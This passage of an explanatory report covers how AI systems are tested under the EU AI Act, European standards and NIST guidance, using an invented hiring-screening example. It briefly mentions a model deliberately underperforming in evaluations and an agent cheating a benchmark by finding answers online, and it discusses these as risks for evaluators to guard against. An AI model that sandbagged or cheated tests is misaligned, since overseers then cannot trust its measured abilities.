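These protections are sensible, but they make the results harder to interpret. Suppose applicants with long employment gaps expect the software to mark them down and refuse to take part. The hypothetical provider would then have the least data on the people most at risk. Some applicants may also agree only because they fear that refusing would look bad, even though the employer is not allowed to hold it against them. Once the system is on sale, the Act no longer requires consent. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system, but the Act gives them no right to opt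 out.

The amendment extended Article 60's rules on real-world trials, which had covered only Annex III systems, to AI in many Annex I products. For other Annex I products, such as vehicles and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow trials and under what detailed rules.

### Who checks the results

Nobody outside the company has to check a hiring system's tests before the system goes on sale. The provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that it complies with the Act, and registers it in the EU database. Some other systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need one. Their providers can still assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in a medical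 device or other Annex I product goes through the product's usual assessment, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

After a system is released, a market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain test records through the market surveillance authority. If the same company or group of companies develops both a general-purpose model and a hiring system based on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead. The invented provider would remain under its national authority if it had bought its model from someone else.

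The EU duties cover much more than New York City's published bias audits, including security and data quality, but applicants can't read the EU test reports. Self-assessment is cheaper than outside assessment and avoids a queue for qualified assessors, who may be few. But the same company then chooses the metric, the threshold and the data, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed.

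### What the provider in the invented example must produce

Before it sells the screening system, the invented provider needs:

- A record of the risks, such as the system ranking suitable women too low, with the measures it took and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk (Article 9).
- The metrics and thresholds, including the minimum ratio of 0.90, with proof that it set them before the test (Article 9(8)).
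- A description of the 400 test applications. It should cover where they came from, who judged them suitable, and which jobs or groups are missing (Article 10).
- The results of its search for bias and the action it took, in this case removing the rule on employment gaps (Article 10).
- Evidence of robustness and security, for instance from the tests with different file formats and hidden instructions (Article 15).
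- Signed and dated reports of all its tests, including the one the system failed with a ratio of 0.80 (Annex IV).
- An explanation of why its metrics suit a system that ranks job applicants (Annex IV, point 4).
- Instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and when it may be lower (Articles 13 and 15).
- A plan for monitoring the system after release (Article 72).
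- A signed declaration that the system complies (Article 47).

An employer can unintentionally become responsible for this whole list by configuring a general chatbot, not previously classed as high-risk, to rank job applicants. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, so the Act treats the employer as the provider. The original supplier must cooperate, which can include giving access for testing. But the amended Article 25 releases the supplier from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a term would have to produce the evidence without the supplier's help.

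### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is separate from the provider's testing. The provider tests a product that it may sell to hundreds of customers, while the deployer assesses how its own use of that product could affect people. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed. It also sets out how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

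The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The employer in the invented example is an ordinary private company, so it would be exempt, but a city council that bought the same system would have to do the assessment.

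A deployer can complete the assessment without measuring anything. The deployer may draw on the accuracy figures in the provider's instructions and, since the amendment, can include parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. The provider has to test the system but may know little about a particular customer's recruiters. Neither duty therefore guarantees that anyone will measure how the system performs at the council. The council could measure this by repeating the provider's test on its own past applications, with its own recruiters reading the list.

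### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

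Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations (floating-point operations). The wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

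The presumption makes classification much easier because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, whereas a benchmark score requires a finished model and agreement on the right benchmark. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and a poor one when developers find ways to get more capability from less training. The Commission can therefore adjust the threshold, and it can also designate a model that falls below it. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model, which include its size, training data and number of users, as well as benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, such as how well it adapts to new tasks and how autonomously it works. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a score.

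Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must document this testing and use the results to reduce systemic risks. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity but, unlike Article 15, does not separately require robustness. Nolte and colleagues include Article 55 in their criticism.

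The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it undertake to assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Providers can use methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing), simulations and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. For each risk, they define measurable levels in advance, based mainly on what the model can do, and decide which levels they will accept.

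The chapter is more specific about the quality of tests than the Act is for hiring systems. Evaluations should be reproducible and have both internal and external validity, which roughly means that the test supports its conclusion and that the conclusion holds outside the test. Evaluators should also try to bring out a model's full abilities, using as much skill and as many resources as a realistic attacker would have. Otherwise, a model might seem safe only because nobody prompted it well or because it deliberately underperformed. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

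Signing the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, as the European Union confirmed in the recitals to the amendment. A company can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate.

None of the four risks concerns hiring. A model could do well in every evaluation under the Code and still rank women below equally suitable men, so the hypothetical provider would have to run its own tests even if it built its system on a thoroughly evaluated model. Under Article 25, the provider and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

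## What European standards add to those duties

The AI Act requires the invented provider to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to test for it, but leaves the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. By late October 2026, only the quality management standard had any legal effect. The drafts explain how to organise a test and calculate a score, but under the risk management draft, the provider decides what result is good enough.

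### How a standard gets its legal effect

The Commission requests a harmonised standard, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts it. The committee's members come from industry, universities and civil society. Commission staff attend meetings but don't write any of the text. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

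The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In the Commission's words, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof", so an authority that thinks the provider has broken the law has to show it.

An annex to each standard lists which of the Act's requirements its clauses correspond to, and the presumption covers only those requirements. If the invented provider followed a cited standard on logging, an inspector would presume that its logs were adequate but could still ask it to justify its system's accuracy. Providers can also demonstrate compliance without using the standards, but they then lose the presumption.

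### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start a year later, and providers would have had to prepare for them without knowing what the standards would require.

The European Union cited the late standards as one reason for postponing those duties. It judged that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

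| Standard | Subject | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment since May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Robustness | In development |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project begun in August |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Draft, out for comment since March |

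The letters "prEN" mark a draft. CEN and CENELEC have changed how they divide the 18229 series since they started it. Part 1 used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and the risk management draft still cites it under that title, but the published draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Accuracy used to be in Part 2 with robustness and will now have its own Part 4, so older guides that list accuracy under Part 2 are out of date.

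Part 4, which covers accuracy, is the part most likely to be late. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its starting date as 4 August 2026, only 16 months before the duties apply to hiring systems. The quality management standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation, and at that pace Part 4 would gain legal effect in January 2030. It should go faster because the committee can reuse its work on Part 2, but the Commission also needs time to review and cite it, which took three months for the quality management standard.

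The Commission proposed in October to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a substitute for standards that aren't ready.

The standards process has drawn complaints about openness as well as speed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the bodies writing the AI standards work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Papers from her inquiry include calls to publish the committees' minutes and working documents and to give the public's interests more weight. This matters for measurement because the committees can settle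 questions that lawmakers left open, such as what counts as evidence that a risk is acceptable, and job applicants are unlikely to take part in those decisions.

### The finished standard: quality management

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider manages development, documentation and checks. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect when it was cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation.

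The Commission wanted a new standard because the aims and definitions of the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, differ from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

For testing, the standard mainly adds a schedule. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, it has to cover the procedures for examining, testing and validating a system before, during and after development, and how often to carry them out. This should prevent a provider from testing only once, before launch, but the provider could still regularly test the wrong thing, such as agreement with past recruiters' choices.

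### The draft on risk management

The draft prEN 18228 is closer to the question of what result is good enough. CEN-CENELEC based it on the principles of product safety.

Management first adopts a policy for establishing acceptability criteria, and the provider then sets criteria for each residual risk and for all the residual risks together. The combined criteria are necessary because a system can pass every separate check and still be unacceptable overall. In the invented example, the gap between men and women and the gap between younger and older applicants might each be tolerable, but an older woman could be disadvantaged by both.

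Next, the provider estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the provider works through a hierarchy of controls, verifies that they are effective, and evaluates the remaining risk.

The clause on testing has four parts: general requirements, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The written plan sets out the objectives of the tests and how and when to achieve them. It goes into the risk management file, where an inspector could later compare it with what the provider did. A separate monitoring process is meant to keep the testing in line with the plan. The final report summarises the tests and, by definition, "may contain statistical analysis". This wording makes the analysis optional, which is weak for a report that might rest on 400 applications.

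The draft defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This testing can cover usability as well as performance, so the hypothetical provider could use it to learn whether recruiters read past the first screen of names, which it could not learn from a set of old applications.

The draft specifies no acceptable level of risk, so a provider has to argue for its own threshold. It also has to connect its limit on a metric, such as the minimum ratio of 0.90 in the invented example, to the criterion, which is a limit on risk. The two are easy to confuse, but the ratio alone doesn't measure risk.

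Suppose that 500 suitable women apply to the employer each year and that 60% of suitable men reach the part of the list that recruiters read. At a ratio of 0.90, 54% of the women do, so recruiters see 30 fewer women than at parity. At 0.75, they see 75 fewer. If the provider has 200 similar customers, it would be accepting a total shortfall of about 6,000 women a year with a threshold of 0.90, or 15,000 with 0.75. These invented figures don't settle which threshold is acceptable, but a provider that has to write down such figures will find 0.75 harder to defend than a provider that records only the ratio.

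Two annexes deal with the hardest parts of this argument. One covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and the other covers the objective evidence behind those criteria. Both are informative, which in a standard means that they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

### Standards for calculating the score

Other standards deal with metrics themselves. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft prEN 18281 on computer vision, defines several dozen metrics and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects or generating images. It states that no metric suits every task, because a detector must identify and locate objects in a picture, whereas generated images must be realistic and varied.

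Much of the draft's value is in details that people often leave out of reports. Suppose a system draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. To count its correct detections, a tester must decide how well a box has to fit. The usual method divides the area where the system's box and the true box overlap by the total area they cover, and counts the system's box as correct if the result reaches a limit, typically 0.5. A box that scores 0.6 would count under that limit but not under a limit of 0.7. Two companies could therefore report different detection rates for identical output unless both follow the same procedure and state the limit.

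Other rules would be just as useful in hiring. When one class is much larger than another, testers must use a metric that corrects for the imbalance. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a system that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the system's accuracy on suitable applicants and its accuracy on unsuitable ones, gives it 50%, no better than random guessing. Testers must also guard against calculations that have no meaningful answer, such as a selection rate for a group with nobody in the test set, and every numerical result must be fully reproducible.

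CEN cautions that such scores are measurements at one point in time under defined conditions and don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The choice of metric should also reflect where people will use the system and how an error would harm them.

EN ISO/IEC 23282 similarly covers evaluation methods for language processing systems. A third standard, ISO/IEC 4213, covers classification and recommendation. The invented screening system would probably need EN ISO/IEC 23282 for the component that reads applications and ISO/IEC 4213 for the ranking.

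### What providers can use in the meantime

Until the accuracy standard is available, providers have to rely on guidance without the same legal force. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued non-binding guides on accuracy and robustness. Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE and in Luxembourg have published a mapping from the Act's duties to verification activities, with an automotive case. Providers can use such a mapping to find duties they have no test for. But verification checks a system against specified requirements, so someone must first turn "appropriate accuracy" into a requirement that can be verified.

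The hypothetical provider could already adopt the drafts' better ideas, such as using a metric that corrects for imbalance and recording enough detail for others to reproduce the score. This would not give it a presumption of conformity, and the drafts may change, but it would have much less to redo when the final versions appear.

### Process standards or numerical limits

Process standards suit a law that covers many different uses, and they go out of date more slowly. A minimum accuracy chosen in 2023, when the Commission made its request, would probably be too easy for 2026 models to meet, and companies might stop improving accuracy once they reached it.

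A provider can also meet a numeric limit without making its system fairer. The invented system failed its first test because it placed 60% of suitable men near the top of the list but only 48% of suitable women. The provider could have passed by ranking men lower until only 53% of the suitable men were near the top. That would have raised the ratio between the two rates from 0.80 to 0.91 without helping any women. The provider could also have left everyone with an employment gap out of the test set, which would have hidden the rule that caused the problem. A legal limit of 0.90 would achieve little unless the standard also fixed the test data and added a second metric, such as the share of all suitable applicants that the system finds.

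The case for numerical limits is stronger in Europe than under NIST's voluntary framework because a provider that follows a standard cited by the Commission is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, a provider that chose a lenient threshold and documented every step would probably benefit from this presumption of conformity. An authority that objected would have to prove the threshold unacceptable without a figure in the standard to cite. For hiring systems, which no outside body has to check before sale, this would place a lot of trust in the provider's own judgement.

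Limits seem most workable for narrow tasks where experts agree on the metric and can share a test set. Hiring doesn't yet meet these conditions, since jobs differ and there is no agreed record of who was suitable. A standard could still specify how to measure hiring systems now and set the minimum once enough providers have reported comparable results. The computer vision draft already moves in this direction by including typical score ranges for some methods. These ranges are only informative, but they would give an inspector a reason to question a score far below them.

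## What a measurement plan should contain

The draft European standard on risk management would require the invented provider to write a test plan, but would leave it to choose the metrics and thresholds. A useful plan settles ten matters before anyone sees a result, roughly in this order:

1. the decision that the results will inform
2. the exact version of the system and its context of use
3. the risks the test covers and those it leaves out
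4. the construct, metric and dataset for each risk
5. the test procedure
6. the threshold
7. the analysis
8. the testers and how independent they are
9. the report
10. the events that trigger a retest

Evaluators who start in the middle, usually with a dataset they already have, tend to measure whatever that dataset happens to contain.

For language models, the main technical guide to these choices is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft of voluntary guidance from January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. It covers three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. As of early December 2026, NIST had not announced a final version.

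In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on the draft. The network is a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide is for outside evaluators who test models with existing benchmarks. The guide follows NIST's first two stages but has no section on the third.

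### Defining objectives and selecting benchmarks

NIST's first practice is to define the objectives of the evaluation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA advises evaluators to establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If the invented employer is deciding whether to buy the screening system, it needs a comparison with manual screening. If it is deciding how far down the list its recruiters should read, it needs results at several list lengths. Without a stated decision, the employer may get a score that doesn't help it choose.

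The plan should then identify the system exactly, including the model's version and instructions, the ranking rule, and the jobs and recruiters the system will serve. Otherwise the provider may test one version and sell another, and the employer won't know whether the test results still apply.

The context of use includes how closely people check the output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but not for one that works alone. The invented system assists recruiters, who decide whom to interview, but the plan should describe it as effectively working alone for applicants ranked so low that nobody reads their applications.

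The plan should then list the risks the test covers and those it leaves out, which NIST's MEASURE function also asks organisations to document. Otherwise, readers may assume that a good result covers harms nobody tested. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tried out NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations by testing language models for racial bias when they recommend homes to buyers. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations conclude that the most important decisions are about what to measure and why, because even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms.

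The plan needs a construct, a metric and a dataset for each risk it covers. The International Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely and measure its components separately. Suitability for a job might combine qualifications and experience, for instance, and a single score could hide that a system ignores one of them. The metric depends on the objective. In the network's hiring example, an employer worried about missing strong candidates would prioritize recall, the share of suitable applicants that the system finds, while an employer that wants to filter out unsuitable people would prioritize precision, the share of selected applicants who are suitable.

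NIST's second practice is selecting benchmarks. The network suggests surveying public benchmarks and recording whether each one measures the construct directly, is related to it, or predicts a real outcome. Evaluators should also read some of the items, check how many there are and how much they vary, and consider the risk of contamination. If every leading model scores near the top of a benchmark, it doesn't help evaluators choose between them.

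Without these checks, a test can be easy to run but irrelevant. The invented provider could report a score of 97% on a public reading test because its system reads CVs, but the employer would learn nothing about which candidates the system ranks first.

### Running the evaluation

The test procedure, or protocol, covers everything the testers do, from choosing items to scoring answers. The draft has four principles for designing one: comparability, similarity to real use, cost control and optimising performance. These can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes the results easier to compare, but may understate the ability of a model that needs different wording. The International Network recommends scoring all models the same way but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

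A measurement plan should include the prompts, because a small change in wording can alter the result. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents, which are AI systems that use tools and decide their own next steps, often coped with real technical faults but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. If the plan doesn't specify the prompt, or at least the method for choosing it, testers can try ten wordings and report the best score, even though customers will use different wording.

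Tools affect both what an agent can do and how it can cheat. A screening agent with web access might find photographs that reveal applicants' sex or ethnicity, even if the employer had removed those details from the applications. In a benchmark test, the same agent might find the answers online. The tools in the test should match those in the product, except where testers have to block a shortcut.

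Sampling settings control the randomness in a model's output. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the model choose less likely words more often. The network warns that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the company hosting the model groups requests. Hosts can also run the same model with a shorter context (the amount of text it can consider at once) or lower numerical precision, so the plan should identify the host too.

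The compute budget limits how much reasoning a model may do and how many attempts it gets. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts at each task, and the attempts are independent. The agent scores 99% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, but only 8% if all five must succeed. More reasoning generally improves performance but costs more, so the invented provider might be tempted to test its system at high effort and sell it at low effort.

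Testers often adjust prompts and settings after seeing early results. The network considers it a common and serious mistake to use the same items for these adjustments and the final score. It suggests starting with three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test.

The repeat test in the invented example broke this requirement. The provider identified the rule on employment gaps by testing the system on 400 applications, then measured the corrected system's ratio of 0.92 on the same 400. The provider removed only one rule, and for a good reason, so the result is probably not far off. But if it had tried twenty corrections and kept the one that passed, the 0.92 could be largely due to luck.

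Splitting the 400 applications would have caused a different problem. With a final set of 100, half from women, the 95% confidence interval for the same ratio would run from about 0.65 to 1.28, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A provider with so few applications would do better to collect new ones for the final test.

Testers should also start with small trial runs and read transcripts, because an average score can hide a broken test. When NFHA checked its housing data by hand, it found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

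### Thresholds, analysis and testers

A measurement plan should state what will happen if a system misses a threshold. Without that agreement, the easiest response to a ratio of 0.88 when the minimum is 0.90 is to decide that it's close enough.

The analysis section of the plan covers the statistical method, the groups to compare, and the treatment of crashed runs and missing data. If the plan omits these, testers can change the result by deciding afterwards which items count. Suppose that in its first test the invented system could not read 20 of the 200 women's applications and ranked them last. If the testers excluded those 20, the women's rate would rise from 96 out of 200 to 96 out of 180, and the ratio from 0.80 to 0.89. NIST AI 800-3 argues for choosing an explicit statistical model and illustrates this approach with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

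Evaluators can commit to these choices through preregistration, which means documenting and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they begin work with the model. The International Network describes this as best practice, though only in its glossary. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for it.

The plan should also state who chooses the data, who runs the test, who pays for it and who can stop a release. If one team does all of this, it has an incentive to keep adjusting the test until the system passes, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the team has done so. The employer in the invented example could make the test independent without hiring a laboratory, by having its own recruiters assemble the final test set and keep it from the provider.

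NIST also has a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on original datasets which outsiders submit and keep private. This guards against contamination, but the results would be about models, and the employer needs to know about the whole screening system.

### Reporting and retesting

NIST's third stage covers statistical analysis, sharing the details of an evaluation, and making qualified claims. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the settings and the versions of the model and code, so that another tester can repeat the work. In the draft, NIST suggests considering results for individual items as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

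Complete openness has drawbacks, because published test items can contaminate later tests and job applications contain personal data. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive data.

A qualified claim covers only what was tested. NIST has observed elsewhere that people generalise some AI evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification. The hypothetical provider could report that, among 400 suitable past applicants, women reached the top part of the list at 0.92 times the rate of men, but not that its system is fair to women. The plan should also specify what the report must contain, so that the provider can't leave out unwelcome results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments may otherwise rely on selectively reported information.

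The last part of the plan lists the events that make a result out of date. For the invented system, these could include a new model version, a changed prompt or ranking rule, a new type of job, or a pattern of complaints. Without this list, the employer might keep relying on a test of software that the provider has since updated several times.

The scoring method can also change. NFHA warns that an evaluation can break down when a company withdraws the language model that scores the answers. The plan should explain how to replace that model and how to check that the replacement gives similar scores.

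### Gaps in the guides and requests for changes

The International Network's guide doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, uplift studies, adversarial testing, or propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A tendency to rank women below equally suitable men is arguably a propensity. The invented provider would probably have to build its own test for it, and would get no advice from the guide on what ratio is acceptable.

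The guide also concentrates on models. The network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but UK AISI reported in an earlier post that the members had not decided how to do it. Singapore's institute has since published advice on realistic test environments and representative data for such tests.

Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. An average success rate of 70% doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same 30% of tasks every time or on a different 30% in each run. Developers can work on a fixed set of failing tasks, but failures that change between runs are much harder to manage. The researchers therefore want evaluators to repeat each task, vary the wording and conditions, check whether the agent can tell when it's likely to fail, and report how severe the failures are.

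The researchers based these requests on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Newer models may be more reliable, but evaluators would need repeated runs to find out.

NFHA and its co-signatories want evaluation objectives in areas such as housing and employment to include tests for discrimination. These would cover disparate treatment, in which a system gives different outputs for identical inputs from people in different protected groups, and disparate impact, in which outcomes are worse for one group. They also asked NIST for:

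- stricter standards in high-stakes areas, with results for each group and monitoring after release
- a record of whether each benchmark can detect such disparities
- human review and field tests alongside benchmarks
- advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm

There is a good case for the draft's narrower scope. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A guide to one method can be specific enough to follow, and NIST is covering other methods separately. It has published NIST AI 800-4 on monitoring and the TEVV-Athlon draft on real-world impact. In November it added a draft on uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for comment until 22 February 2027.

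The centre's remit is another reason. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its evaluations of national security risks focus on areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so it may not be the right body to set standards for housing or hiring. The guide is also voluntary, so NIST can't use it to impose the mandatory tests that NFHA wants for some uses.

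These arguments are stronger against some requests than others. Field tests and monitoring can reasonably go in separate documents. But running a benchmark five times is still automated benchmarking, so the better objection to the Princeton proposal is its cost. An automated test can also check for disparate treatment by comparing a system's scores for two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so including it would not widen the method. If NIST leaves such tests out, an organisation could follow the guide carefully, get a reproducible capability score for a hiring system, and never learn whether the system discriminates.

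### A completed row

The plan for the invented system would have one row for each risk. The row below, which is also invented, covers the harm to suitable women. It requires new applications because the provider has already used the original 400 to correct the system. To prevent the provider from passing by ranking men lower, the threshold also requires the system to place at least 54% of all suitable applicants in the part of the list that recruiters read, which is the share the original version achieved.

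| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The system ranks suitable women so low that recruiters don't read their applications, while they do read those of equally suitable men. |
| Construct | Equal access to recruiters' attention for equally suitable women and men |
| Metric | The share of suitable women who reach the part of the list that recruiters normally read, divided by the share of suitable men who do; also the share of all suitable applicants who reach it |
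| Data | 1,000 suitable applications, half from women, that played no part in earlier tests and reflect the employer's mix of jobs. Two experienced recruiters judge suitability without seeing the rankings. |
| Threshold | A ratio of at least 0.90, with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval at 0.80 or above; and at least 54% of all suitable applicants |
| Action on failure | The employer delays the launch. The provider finds and corrects the cause, and the testers repeat the test on applications that the provider has not seen. |

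The system would pass if 55% of the women and 60% of the men reached the top part of the list, which would give a ratio of 0.92 with a confidence interval of about 0.82 to 1.02. Ranking men lower until the ratio reached 0.91 would no longer work, because the system would then find only 50.5% of the suitable applicants (48% of the women and 53% of the men).

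## Turning a harm into a measurable quantity and checking the measure

In the completed row of the invented plan, the harm is that recruiters don't read suitable women's applications, and the measure is a ratio between two selection rates. To define that ratio, somebody had to choose what "suitable" means, which part of the list matters and which groups to compare. If they chose badly, the system could pass with a ratio of 0.92 while the harm continued. Social scientists face the same difficulty in measuring ideology or democracy, which nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

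### From a concept to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things an evaluator can observe. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, including any instructions for human judges. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

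In the invented example, the background concept is "unfair screening". A rejected woman may use the term to mean that a less qualified man got the interview. A blind applicant may mean that the software couldn't read the file her screen reader produced. Others object to any ranking that nobody will explain to them. These meanings are all reasonable, and one number can't measure them all.

To systematise the concept, the employer picks one meaning: screening is unfair if suitable women are less likely than equally suitable men to reach the part of the list that recruiters normally read. It then chooses indicators, the variables it will record for each applicant. Here they are sex, suitability, and whether the applicant reached that part of the list. It combines them by dividing the share of suitable women who reached that part by the share of suitable men who did. The employer also needs to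 define "suitable", for example as meeting every essential requirement in the job description, with part-time experience counting in full.

The instrument consists of the guidelines the two recruiters follow when they judge applications, a rule for settling their disagreements, the software that records each applicant's position, and the formula. The testers apply it to the two versions of the system and get measurements of 0.80 and 0.92. They must also decide which applications to sample and from what population. Wallach and colleagues treat that choice separately because social scientists often start with a dataset they already have.

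The framework's main benefit is that it separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the procedure. If disabled applicants object that the test compares only women and men, more careful judging won't answer their objection. If the recruiters judged carelessly, the procedure needs fixing but the definition can stay as it is. The definition is also written in ordinary language, so people who can't read code can argue about it.

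AI researchers often skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Their creators started from a general definition of a stereotype and went straight to collecting material from crowdworkers. The workers had to decide for themselves what counted as a stereotype, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation did. This makes the scores hard to interpret.

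### When cost stood in for need

A health algorithm used across the United States is a well-known example of a failed proxy. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems wanted to find the patients who needed them most. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, as most of the industry's algorithms did. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more.

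*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But it looked biased when judged by illness. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme (the 97th percentile), Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

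The explanation was that Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and differences in how doctors and patients interact. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

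They also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second figure is well short of the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict. Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

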